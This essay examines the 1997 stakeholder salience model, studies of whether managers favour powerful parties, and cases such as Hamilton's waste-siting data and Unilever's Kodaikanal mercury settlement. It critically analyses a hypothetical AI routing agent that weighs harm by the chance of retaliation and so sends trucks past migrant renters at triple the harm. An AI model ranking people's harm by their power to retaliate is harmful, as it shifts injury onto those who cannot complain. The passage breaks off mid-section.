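# Why power-based stakeholder prioritization can neglect powerless parties harmed by AI

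## How the stakeholder salience model ranks people

Stakeholder theory is a branch of management research about the people and groups that an organization depends on or affects. Salience is the degree to which a decision-maker prioritizes one party's claim over others. The best-known model of salience dates from 1997 and concerns company managers. It is also relevant to AI systems, because companies and public bodies now leave many decisions about people to these systems, which must also prioritize some claims over others. Power, roughly the ability to reward or retaliate, plays a large part in the model. If an AI system prioritized claims in the same way, people who cannot retaliate might get less protection from the same harm.

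In a long dispute over traffic in Los Angeles, for example, residents blamed the navigation app Waze, which works out routes from live information its users send in, for filling once-quiet streets with commuters. CityLab (2015) reported that complaints were flooding city council offices, mainly from relatively wealthy districts near the I-405 freeway. Insurance Journal's *Waze Causing L.A. Traffic Headaches, Councilman Wants Legal Action* (2018) described especially bad problems on Echo Park's Baxter Street, one of the steepest in the city, where residents had complained of crashes and spinouts. Waze's chief executive, Noam Bardin, answered that the company did not control traffic. In a statement that GovTech printed, he said that if the city found a dangerous condition, it should legally reclassify the road, and the Waze map would reflect the change.

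A household that could influence the city government could therefore eventually change the route. None of these reports suggests that Waze ranked streets by their residents' influence. But if a routing system did, and counted a street's danger only to the extent that its residents were likely to complain, hire a lawyer or persuade a councilman, traffic would shift toward streets where nobody did these things, no matter how many cars spun out there.

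In 1984, the management scholar R. Edward Freeman defined a stakeholder as any person or group who can affect an organization's actions or is affected by them. The residents, the drivers and the city all fit this definition, but they have different relationships to the software. A principal is a party whose instructions an AI system acts on, such as its developer, the business that deploys it or its user. Everyone else the system deals with or affects is a non-principal. In *Claude’s Constitution*, which describes how the AI company Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, the principals are Anthropic itself, businesses that build on the models, and users. Anthropic distinguishes them from people whose interests the model should weigh without acting on their behalf. Some non-principals take part in the exchange, such as the other side in a negotiation. The tenant on Baxter Street takes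 no part and may never have opened the app.

A non-principal can be very powerful. The city of Los Angeles does not give Waze instructions, but it can sue the company or change the legal status of the roads on Waze's map. A powerless party is someone who is affected by a decision but cannot reward or penalize the decision-maker, or readily get others to do so.

### Three attributes and seven classes

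In *Toward a Theory of Stakeholder Identification and Salience*, Mitchell, Agle and Wood (1997) started from Freeman's definition because it excludes no one in advance. But almost anyone can affect a large company or be affected by one, and managers have limited time. Other scholars had narrowed the definition, some to people with a legitimate claim and others to people with influence. Mitchell and colleagues thought it was a mistake to choose between the two. A minority stockholder in a closely held company has a legitimate claim but little power, while a corporate raider has power but, in the current managers' eyes, no legitimacy. Their model therefore uses both attributes and adds a third, urgency.

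In the stakeholder salience model, power is a relationship in which one actor can get another to do something it would not otherwise have done. The model divides power by the resource the actor uses, following the sociologist Amitai Etzioni. Coercive power rests on physical force or restraint, utilitarian power on money and goods, and normative power on symbols such as prestige and esteem. The examples given for dismissed employees are shootings at postal facilities, suits for wrongful dismissal, and speaking out on talk radio. A lawsuit and a press campaign are therefore both forms of power in the model. Parties can gain or lose power as their access to these means changes.

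Mitchell and colleagues use Suchman's 1995 definition of legitimacy as a general perception that an entity's actions are desirable, proper or appropriate within some socially constructed system of norms and beliefs. That perception can be mistaken. It also differs from a moral claim, which is what others owe a party for moral reasons, whether or not anyone recognizes or enforces it. Some later theorists have proposed replacing perceived legitimacy with moral legitimacy.

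Urgency is the degree to which a claim calls for immediate attention. A claim is urgent only if the claimant finds delay unacceptable and considers the matter critical. Mitchell and colleagues do not specify why a claimant might consider something critical. For example, a family may consider stock it has held for generations critical, however badly the stock performs.

The model treats each attribute as either present or absent, which gives seven combinations with at least one attribute. Mitchell and colleagues admit that this is a simplification, because each attribute comes in degrees.

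| Class | Attributes | Predicted salience | Example in Mitchell and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dormant | Power | Low | Laid-off employees who could sue but have not |
| Discretionary | Legitimacy | Low | Soup kitchens that receive company donations |
| Demanding | Urgency | Low | A lone picketer outside headquarters |
| Dominant | Power, legitimacy | Moderate | Owners and major creditors |
| Dangerous | Power, urgency | Moderate | Saboteurs and wildcat strikers |
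| Dependent | Legitimacy, urgency | Moderate | Residents after the Exxon Valdez oil spill |
| Definitive | All three | High | Stockholders who forced out top managers at IBM and General Motors in 1993 |

The model's central proposition is that a party's salience rises with the number of attributes managers perceive it to have. One attribute gives low salience, two moderate and three high. A party with none is a nonstakeholder, or at most a potential stakeholder.

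The model ranks people by how many of three attributes they have (power, legitimacy and urgency), rather than by power alone. A dependent party, which has legitimacy and urgency but no power, should therefore get more attention than a dormant party whose only attribute is power, such as a great deal of money. Mitchell and colleagues argue that power does little on its own, because it needs legitimacy to become authority and urgency to be used. They wrote partly to oppose theories of the firm that explain managers' attention by power alone, which they thought led to an amoral picture of business.

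However, a party without power can have at most moderate salience, no matter how legitimate and urgent its claim is, because high salience requires all three attributes. Counting the attributes equally is also hard to reconcile with the article's own descriptions. Dominant and dependent parties each have two attributes, so the model predicts the same salience for both. Yet dominant parties typically have board seats, an investor relations office or a human resources department, and Mitchell and colleagues write that their influence "is assured". Dependent parties, by contrast, rely on others to secure what they get. The proposition doesn't explain this difference because it gives the attributes no weights. Researchers have since tested on real managers whether power counts for more than the other two attributes.

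### Where people without power lose out

Managers respond to the power, legitimacy and urgency they perceive. Mitchell and colleagues treat all three attributes as socially constructed and accept that managers may misjudge who has them. Claimants can also misjudge their own position. For example, people living near a nuclear power plant that is about to melt down have a serious claim on the plant, but they may not know how critical the situation is or how little time they have, and so may not act.

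The neighbors can't speak up about a danger they don't know about. If managers don't see it either, the neighbors also lack urgency in the model, because urgency depends on how critical a matter seems and how unacceptable delay seems. They then move from the dependent class to the discretionary class, along with soup kitchens, and managers feel "absolutely no pressure" to engage with them. People harmed by software can easily end up in the same position. A Los Angeles tenant who noticed more cars outside could reasonably have blamed the long project to widen the I-405 and never thought of an app on other people's phones.

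Urgent claims also rank low when the people making them have neither power nor perceived legitimacy. Mitchell and colleagues call these demanding stakeholders "mosquitoes buzzing in the ears" of managers, worth passing attention at most. Their example is a picketer whose sign blames a chemical company for the coming end of the world. Few readers would object to ignoring him, but the article also places the early African National Congress (ANC), the movement that fought apartheid in South Africa, in this class. It had an urgent claim but no power, and the ruling culture and government did not regard the claim as legitimate.

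The ANC later turned to coercion and became a dangerous stakeholder, which did not win it the highest salience. It then gave up coercion and gained legitimacy in the eyes of the wider world, which made it a dependent stakeholder of the multinational companies in South Africa. Investors in those companies took up its cause, and their backing made it a definitive stakeholder. The justice of its original claim did not change. While the ANC had only urgency, the model gave no way to distinguish it from the man with the sign, because the people whose perceptions counted saw neither as legitimate.

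Dependent stakeholders have perceived legitimacy and urgency but lack power. Mitchell and colleagues illustrate their situation with the 1989 oil spill from the tanker Exxon Valdez in Prince William Sound, Alaska. Local residents had urgent and legitimate claims on Exxon, as did, in the article's view, marine mammals, birds and the natural environment. None of them had much power over the company, so they had to rely on the advocacy of a more powerful stakeholder or the benevolence of Exxon's management. The Alaska state government and the court system were already dominant stakeholders, with power over Exxon and a recognized right to use that power, and they provided guardianship for the region's citizens, animals and ecosystems. The residents gained power through their ally in government and moved into the definitive class.

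The example is meant to be encouraging, and it partly is, because it shows that weakness need not be permanent. But it also shows how much the outcome depended on the ally. The residents' losses were just as real before the state stepped in, yet the model predicted high salience for them only afterwards. An ally has to notice the harm, have authority over the company and think the case is worth pursuing. The Alaskans' state government met all three conditions. Someone harmed by a foreign company's software may have no government with authority over that company, and may not be able to show any official what the software did.

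Powerless parties can also rely on managers' benevolence. Mitchell and colleagues expect managers' own values to strengthen or weaken the effect of the three attributes, though they do not develop the point. The nearest counterpart in an AI system is whatever concern for outsiders its developer has managed to build into it. Anthropic, for instance, asks Claude to keep caring about the wellbeing of people in a conversation who are not its principals. In a negotiation, Claude should be honest and considerate toward the other party without representing that party's interests. People outside the conversation have to rely on Anthropic's more general instruction to avoid broader harms. These are statements of intent, and Anthropic warns that the model's behavior may not always match them. A powerless party who relies on them is in much the same position as the Alaskans who hoped for the goodwill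 of Exxon's management.

### From describing attention to prescribing it

Mitchell and colleagues wrote that identifying a firm's stakeholders requires a normative theory, which gives reasons why managers should consider certain parties, while explaining whom managers actually attend to requires a descriptive one. On salience, they "do not argue that managers should pay attention to this or that class"; they claim only that managers with certain ends and perceptions do. Read this way, the remark about mosquitoes is a prediction of how managers will behave, not a judgment about what the picketer deserves.

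The model does not separate description from prescription as cleanly as that disclaimer suggests. The article states that its typology of classes rests on a normative assumption, that the three attributes identify "those entities to whom managers should pay attention". Since power is one of the three, the typology assumes, before any manager has been observed, that the ability to disrupt a firm is a reason for its attention. A party with none of the attributes does not count as a stakeholder, even though Freeman's definition would include anyone the firm affects. The article's last page also advises managers directly that they must attend to power and urgency if they are to serve the legal and moral interests of legitimate stakeholders.

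A decent argument for that advice is that a group with power over a firm can disrupt it so badly that the firm fails or can no longer meet anyone's legitimate claims. Even a manager who wants to do right by the weak therefore has good reason to know who holds power. But this is no reason to think that a claim deserves more weight because a powerful party makes it. A firm can prepare for a lawsuit without deciding that the plaintiff's injury is worse than that of a neighbor who stays silent.

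Practical use tends to blur the difference between predicting how managers rank stakeholders and telling them how to do it. Mitchell and colleagues hoped that their model would improve managers' techniques by adding legitimacy and urgency to methods that had emphasized power and interests. They thought it might even make managers more sensitive to the moral side of their decisions. *Taking stock of the stakeholder salience tradition* (Khurram, Pestre and Charreire Petit, 2019) reviewed 57 articles and called the theory a powerful tool for "identifying and prioritizing stakeholders". The abstract of *Stakeholder Identification And Salience After 20 Years*, a retrospective on the model, still presents the task as explaining how managers assess salience. But a manager who sets priorities with the model is treating its prediction that managers will give low priority to a party with one attribute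 as an instruction to do so.

Ajmani, Houtti and colleagues (2026) imagine a system that predicts reoffending for judges, and ask whose views its designers should consider. One candidate is a researcher with a paper deadline, who has urgency but neither legitimacy nor power. Their paper, *Thought Experiments for Conceptual Work*, cites Mitchell and colleagues as noting that such people "should not be prioritized" over those with legitimacy or power. The 1997 article does not recommend this, but it does say that such claims do not warrant more than passing attention, so the misreading is understandable. Ajmani and colleagues do not rank people by power themselves, but try out a rule that values the views of those to whom the system has a moral or contractual obligation.

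The choice of attributes matters just as much. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025), a stakeholder analysis of AI supply chains, includes all three attributes but concentrates on urgency and power, on the ground that these supply chains are too new to have settled standards of legitimacy. That is a sensible reason for a study, but ranking people this way would leave dependent parties with urgency alone, putting the residents of Prince William Sound in the same class as the picketer.

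*Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) criticizes the 1997 article in a footnote for offering power, legitimacy and urgency without explaining which of them managers should follow. The 1997 article can leave that question open because it does not try to tell managers whom to favor, but a developer writing a program to sort claims has to answer it because the program needs an order.

Suppose a company wants software to decide which streets its routing team should look at first, and a developer gives each street one point for each attribute its residents have. On one street, homeowners dislike the rush-hour noise. They have a lawyer and know a councilman, so their street gets three points. On a second street, cars keep spinning out and the tenants write in about it, but nobody backs them, so their street gets two. On a third, cars spin out just as often, but the residents don't know why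 the traffic comes and have written to no one, so their street gets at most one. The program ranks the noisy street first and the third street last because it doesn't measure danger, which affects the score only through how pressing the residents find their own complaint.

A manager working from the same list might drive past the last street, see the skid marks and change the order. The program will do that only if someone has given it the means, and until then it will repeat the ordering in every city where the company operates. The 1997 model describes how managers behave, so evidence that they make great efforts for silent neighbors would count against it. That check is lost once a program puts silent neighbors last, because its records will then seem to confirm the model. A later system trained on those records could learn the ordering without anyone writing it down.

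A developer could instead use the typology's three attributes to find parties who have a legitimate and urgent claim but no power, and send their cases first to a person with the authority to act on them. That would help the tenants who write in, but it would still miss the people on the street where no one writes in, unless someone went to look for them.

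## Evidence on whether managers attend to power

The salience model doesn't assign weights to power, legitimacy and urgency, so later researchers tried to find out which matters most. They asked chief executives, event organizers and environmental managers, or studied how companies responded to opposition from activists and neighbors. Most found that power attracts attention, but it was not always the strongest factor, and several of the studies cannot separate its effect from that of legitimacy or publicity.

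### How managers rate the groups around them

Khurram and colleagues list 13 studies that tested the model with data from a single point in time. Five relied at least partly on surveys, four were case studies, and four used company records or other existing data. All 13 support the model in some form, but they mainly support the claim that the attributes together bring a party more attention. That claim could be true whether power accounts for nearly all of the effect or hardly any of it. What happens to people without power depends on the separate effect of each attribute, and researchers disagree about those effects.

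Agle, Mitchell and Sonnenfeld (1999), in *Who matters to CEOs?*, used data from the CEOs of 80 large US firms. They found strong support for the link between stakeholder attributes and salience, but the attributes that mattered differed between stakeholder groups. According to the summary in *Secondary Stakeholder Influence on CSR Disclosure* (Thijssens, Bollen and Hassink, 2015), only legitimacy and urgency were significantly related to salience for shareholders, while all three attributes, including power, were for communities. Khurram and colleagues cite the 1999 study as evidence that urgency is one of the best predictors of salience.

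The shareholder result is weaker evidence against the influence of power than it first appears. If almost every CEO thinks shareholders are powerful, power can't explain why some CEOs rank them higher than others do. A community's power over a company probably varies more between firms, and power did make a difference to the salience of communities. The CEOs also gave shareholders, employees and customers higher salience than governments and communities. Since a government can shut a company down, the CEOs do not seem to have ranked groups only by the damage each could do.

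Agle and colleagues also measured seven of the CEOs' personal values, some self-regarding and some other-regarding. These values had no effect on how strongly the attributes predicted salience, which is discouraging for anyone who must rely on a manager's benevolence. Gifford, who studied shareholder campaigns in 2010, found instead that shareholders did best when they had all three attributes and the target company's managers had values that accommodated the shareholders' concerns. Khurram and colleagues call the evidence on values mixed.

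*A Case Study of Stakeholder Identification and Prioritization by Managers* (Parent and Deephouse, 2007) provides the clearest evidence that managers attend to power. Parent and Deephouse compared the organizing committees of two large sporting events, the Pan American Games and the Games of La Francophonie, mainly by interviewing managers at three levels of seniority. Power had the largest effect on salience, followed by urgency and then legitimacy. Khurram and colleagues add that a party became more salient as it gained more of the three kinds of power, and that utilitarian power (money and goods) mattered most.

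Most of the stakeholders in the two committees' accounts were definitive, dominant or dormant, all classes that have power. The managers rarely mentioned dependent stakeholders, who lack it, so they mostly left powerless people out rather than ranking them low. Two committees are a small sample, and an organizing committee may be unusually attentive to whoever controls money, venues and official approval, because it has to secure them by a fixed date. A manager's seniority and role also affected which stakeholders he or she identified and how salient they seemed, so one manager might count a neighbor as a stakeholder when another would not.

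*Stakeholder salience in corporate environmental strategy* (Fernández Gago and Nieto Antolín, 2004) reports a survey of environmental managers at 277 Spanish manufacturing firms. Fernández Gago's doctoral thesis, *Estrategia medioambiental, stakeholders y valores de los directivos* (2001), gives detailed ratings from what appears to be the same survey. Managers rated ten groups from 1 to 5 on each group's power to impose environmental measures on the firm, the legitimacy and urgency of its environmental demands, and the attention and priority those demands received. The averages were as follows.

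| Group | Power | Legitimacy | Urgency | Salience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public authorities | 4.07 | 3.63 | 3.45 | 3.68 |
| Owners | 3.43 | 3.38 | 3.04 | 3.34 |
| Customers | 3.16 | 3.21 | 2.96 | 3.23 |
| Local community | 3.21 | 3.42 | 3.27 | 3.21 |
| Employees | 2.90 | 3.22 | 2.94 | 3.10 |
| Global community and future generations | 2.99 | 3.40 | 3.14 | 2.95 |
| Business associations | 2.66 | 3.11 | 2.82 | 2.86 |
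| Environmental groups | 2.61 | 2.96 | 3.23 | 2.82 |
| Media | 2.91 | 2.71 | 2.83 | 2.71 |
| Suppliers | 2.19 | 2.53 | 2.32 | 2.35 |

Managers considered owners' environmental demands about as legitimate as those of the global community and future generations, and slightly less urgent. But owners had more power, and their salience was about 0.4 points higher. Employees and the media had almost identical power, but managers saw employees' demands as more legitimate, and employees' salience was also about 0.4 points higher. Power and legitimacy therefore each made a difference when the other was about equal. Urgency made less difference. Environmental groups ranked third on urgency but eighth on salience.

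Across the ten averages, salience has a correlation of about 0.95 with power, 0.91 with legitimacy and 0.79 with urgency (1 would be a perfect correlation). Power has the highest correlation, but ten data points are too few to show that it is more closely related to salience than legitimacy is, especially since groups with more power also tended to have more legitimacy. Managers also disagreed, and their scores for each group were typically spread about a point either side of the average. The averages can't show how any one manager weighed the attributes.

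Other studies rank the attributes differently again. Yang and colleagues concluded in 2014 that power influences decisions more than the other attributes do. Thijssens and colleagues report that in Harvey and Schaefer's 2001 study of British water and electricity utilities, company representatives gave significant salience only to parties with institutional power, such as environmental regulators. Khurram and colleagues suspect that the ranking depends on the kind of organization, with money counting most in companies and legitimacy perhaps counting for more in non-profits. That is plausible, but they offer it as a question for future research.

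*Stakeholder Identification And Salience After 20 Years*, which the three scholars who proposed the 1997 model wrote with Logan Bryan, maps how the model spread through the literature, partly through network analysis. It is good evidence of the model's influence, but Khurram and colleagues found that researchers who use the model still disagree about which part of it matters most.

Most of this evidence consists of managers' own judgments, which creates two problems. A manager who already spends a lot of time on a group may come to think of it as powerful, so attention may cause the rating of power rather than result from it. Managers may also want to look good, and few would tell a researcher that they ignore legitimate claims from people who can't retaliate, so surveys could easily understate how much power influences managers.

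### What companies do under pressure

Eesley and Lenox (2006), in *Firm responses to secondary stakeholder action*, avoided these problems by defining salience in terms of companies' actions instead of managers' perceptions. Secondary stakeholders are groups with no contract or regular business with a firm, such as community organizations and non-governmental organizations (NGOs). Eesley and Lenox collected more than 600 actions by these groups on environmental issues in the United States between 1971 and 2003, and examined when the target company responded positively. According to Thijssens and colleagues, groups with more power and legitimacy were more likely to get what they asked for.

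Boston College's *What drives firm response to stakeholders?* reports that companies have been more responsive to groups with greater financial assets and to requests on issues that the public seems to regard as legitimate. They were also more likely to respond positively when a group targeted several companies at once. A group's wealth has no direct connection with how badly anyone has been hurt, so the finding on assets is fairly direct evidence that power matters. It isn't conclusive, because a rich organization can also afford better research and can pick the campaigns it expects to win. Data on activists' demands also leave out everyone who never made one.

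Stakeholders with urgent claims seem more likely to get a reply than a concession. Khurram and colleagues summarize a 2007 survey by Mattingly, who found that firms cooperated more with stakeholders who had power and legitimacy, but communicated with those who had urgency. For example, a plant might write promptly to a family worried about a chemical smell, but install a new filter when the regulator asks for one.

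*Through the mud or in the boardroom* (2015) found that traditional activist groups relied on boycotts and protests, while religious groups and activist investors relied more on lawsuits and proxy votes (shareholder votes on company resolutions). Boycotts and protests were associated with greater media attention, and lawsuits and proxy votes with investors' perceptions of risk. Someone with no shares and no money for a lawyer is mostly left with boycotts and protests, and depends on journalists taking an interest.

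The main result against power comes from Thijssens and colleagues' own study. They counted how many of 47 environmental items each of 199 large listed companies from an international database had made public. They then scored the environmental NGOs that each company faced on power, urgency and legitimacy. Each attribute was associated with more disclosure when analyzed separately. When all three were analyzed together, only legitimacy had a direct association with disclosure, while power and urgency had indirect associations through legitimacy.

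This result depends heavily on how the researchers measured the attributes. They scored NGOs as more legitimate in managers' eyes if the company had an environmental department, an environmental management system and formal ways of consulting environmental stakeholders. They reasoned that managers who thought environmental groups illegitimate would not pay for these arrangements. But a company with an environmental department has more to publish and more people to write it up, whatever its managers think of environmental groups. Some of the 47 items also concerned management systems, so the measure of legitimacy overlaps with the outcome it is supposed to explain.

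The power score, by contrast, recorded only whether company documents or the press mentioned contact between the company and any environmental NGO, so a small local group counted the same as a large international one. Thijssens and colleagues had planned a finer scale based on the NGOs' assets, international reach and coalitions, but had enough data for only 73 companies. Publishing information is also a cheap response, so a company might disclose its emissions to any group it considers respectable but save expensive concessions for groups that can hurt it.

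Hamilton (1995), in *Testing for environmental racism*, studied a much more consequential decision, where to process more hazardous waste. He compared the zip codes where commercial US waste facilities planned to expand capacity between 1987 and 1992 with those where they planned no net expansion. The population was on average 25 percent non-white in the first group and 18 percent in the second. Hamilton tested three explanations. Polluters or politicians might discriminate outright. Residents with less income or education might be willing to pay less for a clean environment. Or communities might differ in how likely they were to organize against a facility.

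The third explanation fitted best. Residents who organize raise a company's expected costs of expanding near them, and companies planned their expansions where they could expect less organizing. On this account, a waste company that simply weighs the cost of opposition will put more waste near people who are less likely to fight it, even if it has no hostility toward them. The finding does not absolve the companies of a racially unequal result, since discrimination elsewhere, such as in housing or schooling, can leave a neighborhood with fewer means to organize.

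Hamilton's result also supports a 2017 proposal by Ali, which Khurram and colleagues say still needs empirical testing. Ali argued that the salience model should include organization as an attribute, because managers may not regard groups with legitimate claims as stakeholders until those groups have a collective voice. In Hamilton's data, the probability that residents would organize was enough to affect companies' plans.

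### The Kodaikanal mercury case

Surveys and siting plans show patterns across many decisions, but they don't follow a single claim over time. *Mitigating Stakeholder Marginalisation with the Relational Self* (Bondy and Charles, 2018) describes a claim that took about 15 years. It concerned workers exposed to mercury at a factory in Kodaikanal, in the south Indian state of Tamil Nadu. The factory belonged to Hindustan Unilever, part of the consumer goods company Unilever.

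On 7 March 2001, Greenpeace and a local conservation council revealed that the company had dumped glass waste containing mercury at a scrap yard. Local people demonstrated at the factory and forced it to close. The state pollution control board ordered the company to stop activity at the site and cut off its water and electricity.

Compensation for the workers took far longer. In February 2006, former workers petitioned the High Court for money on health grounds. Accounts differ on whether Unilever learned of their health concerns during the 2001 protests or only from this petition. Bondy and Charles write that, either way, the company routinely ignored attempts to discuss compensation.

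On 30 July 2015, Sofia Ashraf posted a rap video about the poisoning. By 4 August it had more than a million views, and Unilever had posted the first of four tweets about Kodaikanal. The next day its chief executive, Paul Polman, tweeted about it from his personal account. On 9 March 2016, Unilever settled, agreeing to make ex gratia payments, which do not concede a legal duty to pay, to 591 former workers or association members and their families. The workers accepted this as final and agreed to withdraw their petition.

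Unilever said it was paying on humanitarian grounds. Bondy and Charles ask why those grounds did not apply equally in 2006 or 2001, and conclude that power made the difference, because Ashraf's video threatened the company's reputation. The timing supports their conclusion, since the workers had waited more than nine years after going to court, while the company spoke up within days of the video.

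However, the case does not isolate the effect of power. The petition was still before the court in 2016, and Unilever may have settled partly to end it. The video could also have made the claim seem more urgent or legitimate. Khurram and colleagues note that press coverage can give a party urgency very quickly. Bondy and Charles chose the case to illustrate how companies neglect weak stakeholders, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

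The workers had some power through their association, a court petition and environmental groups that had publicized the pollution. These did not get them paid before the video, which suggests poor prospects for people who have no such support.

### Whether harm or evidence explains the pattern

Managers may only seem to favor powerful parties. Those parties might also be the ones a decision harms most, or whose harm is easiest to prove. A company that responded only to serious, well-documented harm would then appear to be responding to power.

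Greater harm is a poor explanation for which stakeholders managers attend to. In the Spanish survey, managers gave the most attention to public authorities, who are no more exposed to a factory's pollution than other people. Owners came second, ahead of the local community, which lives with the pollution. The waste study found that companies tend to spare communities that are likely to organize, so communities with more power tend to suffer less harm. In Kodaikanal, the workers' exposure to mercury in the factory had ended long before 2015, so a new injury there can't explain why Unilever suddenly started to respond.

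A better argument for the Spanish managers is that public authorities may speak for people who suffer the pollution, so attention to the authorities may partly be attention to those people. Fernández Gago raises this possibility, and the ratings give it some support. Firms that gave more attention to the authorities also tended to give more to the local community (a correlation of 0.47). But the correlation between attention to the authorities and attention to environmental groups was only 0.09. If the authorities do pass on other people's concerns, they may pass on some much better than others, and a powerless party depends on the authorities hearing its concerns.

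Better documentation is harder to rule out as an explanation. The power score that Thijssens and colleagues used depends on whether documents or the press mention an NGO, so any group they score as powerful must also be documented. *Webs Of Influence*, a study of companies' social performance across countries, connects that performance with stakeholders' direct actions and with how many different kinds of groups take up an issue. It has a related difficulty because it draws on 250 million events that the media reported. If no journalist reported on a poisoned well, such data would omit the well and the people who drank from it.

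Kodaikanal gives some evidence on this point. The dumping was public knowledge in 2001, the pollution board had acted on it, and the workers' health claims had been before a court since 2006. The rap video seems to have brought the case a wider audience more than new proof, although the evidence on the workers' health may also have improved in the meantime, and legal liability remained in dispute.

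Power and documentation are also hard to separate in practice, because power helps produce documentation. A group with money can pay for soil tests, doctors and lawyers, while a group without it has to persuade someone else to do the testing, often the company or an official with little reason to do it. A manager who responds only to documented harm may therefore favor people who could afford the documentation, while sincerely believing that power plays no part in the decision.

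Harvey and Schaefer's study of utilities suggests how this neglect can go unnoticed. According to Khurram and colleagues' summary of the study, parties whom managers don't credit with power, legitimacy or urgency are also less likely to make claims on the company. When these parties stay silent, managers have little reason to reconsider. Hamilton could include such people because he started with neighborhoods and planned facilities, whether or not anyone there had complained.

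## How weighting harm by the chance of retaliation changes a decision

The waste companies in Hamilton's study tended to expand where they could expect less opposition. An AI system could likewise estimate what opposition would cost under every option it considers. For each affected party, it would take the chance that the party imposes a cost on the decision-maker (q) and multiply it by the size of that cost to the decision-maker (L). The cost might be a court award, a fine that follows a complaint, or customers who leave after bad press. The total for an option is then:

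expected cost = sum of q × L over all affected parties

Under the expected-cost rule, the system picks the option with the lowest total expected cost. A system designed to minimize harm would instead add up the harms (H), whether or not anyone could retaliate. Harm can still affect the expected cost, because worse injuries often bring larger awards. But it counts only to the extent that someone can make the decision-maker pay for it, so if q is zero, an injury of any size adds nothing to the total.

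Companies have good reason to estimate what lawsuits will cost them, and people do seem to act on such estimates. *Behavioural factors associated with fear of litigation*, a review of research on caesarean sections, cites an American study in which clinicians who had faced lawsuits from patients were more likely than others to recommend the operation (17.2 versus 11.3 percent). Other studies in the review found smaller effects. Just hearing about a colleague's lawsuit could influence a clinician, so the perceived chance of a lawsuit matters as well as the real one.

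### A worked example with truck routes

Suppose a haulage company uses an AI agent, a program that plans and carries out tasks with little supervision, to choose routes for its trucks. Route A runs past a suburb with organized residents, where noise, fumes and accidents would do 100 units of harm. Route B runs past the homes of migrant renters, where they would do 300 units. The suburb has a 60 percent chance of making the company pay, and the renters have a 5 percent chance. For simplicity, assume that each district counts as one party and that the company's loss from a successful claim (L) equals the harm done (H).

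| | Route A (suburb) | Route B (renters) |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | 100 | 300 |
| Chance of retaliation (q) | 0.6 | 0.05 |
| Expected cost if L equals harm | 60 | 15 |
| Expected cost if renters' damages count at half | 60 | 7.5 |

The agent picks route B, which saves the company 45 units of expected cost but triples the harm. Because the suburb is 12 times as likely to make the company pay, route B stays cheaper until its harm reaches 1,200 units, 12 times the harm on route A. Better measurements of fumes and accidents would therefore not protect the renters unless they showed a difference that large.

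The last row of the table accounts for how courts calculate damages. Awards for injury often include lost earnings, so the same injury can bring a smaller award if the injured person earns little. If the renters' damages come to half of their harm, route B's expected cost falls to 7.5, and the agent would change its choice only if route B's harm exceeded 24 times route A's.

The renters lose out because the two districts have different chances of making the company pay. If both chances were as low as 5 percent, the expected costs would be 5 and 15, and the agent would choose route A. A low chance that applies to everyone causes a different problem, which *Deterrence and Damages* (Craswell, 1999) illustrates with a firm whose activities carry a 1 percent risk of a toxic leak. A leak would do $6 million of damage, but the firm could change its operations to reduce that to $5 million. The change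 would reduce the expected damage by $10,000, so it is worth making if it costs less than that. If the firm always had to pay for its leaks, the change would also reduce its expected liability by $10,000. But if it has only a 25 percent chance of being liable, it saves $2,500 and will reject a change that costs $3,000.

Everyone near Craswell's plant gets too little protection. The truck company would likewise spend too little on quieter trucks, but it would also move traffic away from people who can make it pay and toward people who can't. The agent is only trying to save the company money. It is not applying one of the theories of bargaining in which threats can affect what counts as fair.

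### Why large groups may not retaliate

Large numbers may not protect victims, even when their combined losses are great. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that rational, self-interested people in a large group will not voluntarily act to further their common interest, even if they would all gain and all agree on what to do, unless someone compels them or offers each of them a separate benefit for taking part. Small groups are more likely to act, though often less than would be best for them.

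Suppose one option would cost a million people 1 each, another would cost a single firm 100,000, and bringing a legal claim costs 50. None of the million people will spend 50 to recover 1, but the firm will spend 50 to recover 100,000. If the firm is sure to win, an agent choosing between the options can expect to pay nothing for the first and 100,000 for the second. An agent that follows the expected-cost rule will therefore choose the first, which does ten times as much harm.

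The million people could still pool their money. If a campaign or joint lawsuit to stop the practice cost 100,000, each person would need to contribute only 0.10 to save 1. However, people who paid nothing would benefit too, and no single contribution would decide whether the effort succeeded. Each person therefore does best by letting the others pay, and if most people reason this way, the effort won't be funded.

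Olson used this argument to explain why business was so well represented in American politics. Of 1,247 organizations in an index of lobbies from the late 1940s, 825 represented business. Many industries contain only a few firms, each with enough at stake to help pay for a lobby. Among 421 trade associations in the metal products industry, 153 had fewer than 20 members. Olson contrasted business with the "forgotten groups" who suffer in silence, such as migrant farm laborers, who had urgent common interests but no lobby.

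Large groups can organize if they have another reason to stay together. In Olson's account, doctors joined the American Medical Association partly for its journals and its help with malpractice suits, and its political power was a by-product. The suburb in the truck example might have a homeowners' association that collects compulsory dues to maintain a park. The association could hire a lawyer to fight the trucks without asking for donations. The renters would have to create an organization from scratch, and some may expect to move before a campaign succeeds.

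Olson's conclusion is too strong if it means that large groups never act without compulsion or private rewards. The environmental campaigns that Eesley and Lenox studied often sought benefits for the general public. Olson accepted that altruistic people might act for a common goal, but he thought this usually didn't matter in practice, and he said his theory was not particularly useful for studying charities and religious bodies. His argument is better at explaining why many large groups have a low q than at predicting which ones will find a committed organizer.

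Class actions make retaliation more likely for some of these groups by letting one or a few people sue on behalf of everyone with the same complaint. When an American class action seeks damages, everyone who fits the class definition is usually included unless they opt out, so nobody has to recruit a million members. A lawyer can pay the costs in return for a share of the award. With a claim worth 1 million, a 25 percent share and an even chance of winning, the lawyer expects to earn 125,000, which is enough to justify spending 100,000 on the case. The agent's expected cost for harming the million people is now 500,000, so it chooses to harm the firm instead.

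Class actions work best when everyone has suffered the same kind of loss in the same way, such as an identical overcharge, because courts have to find enough in common between the claims to hear them together. The renters on route B may have different illnesses and injuries, and several companies' trucks may use their road, so a court could easily refuse to combine their claims. Customers can also lose access to class actions by accepting a contract that requires each of them to arbitrate alone.

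### Who makes a claim after an injury

The figures of 60 and 5 percent are invented, so it matters whether real people's chances differ like this. Medical injuries provide some of the best evidence, because researchers can use hospital records to find people who were injured but never complained.

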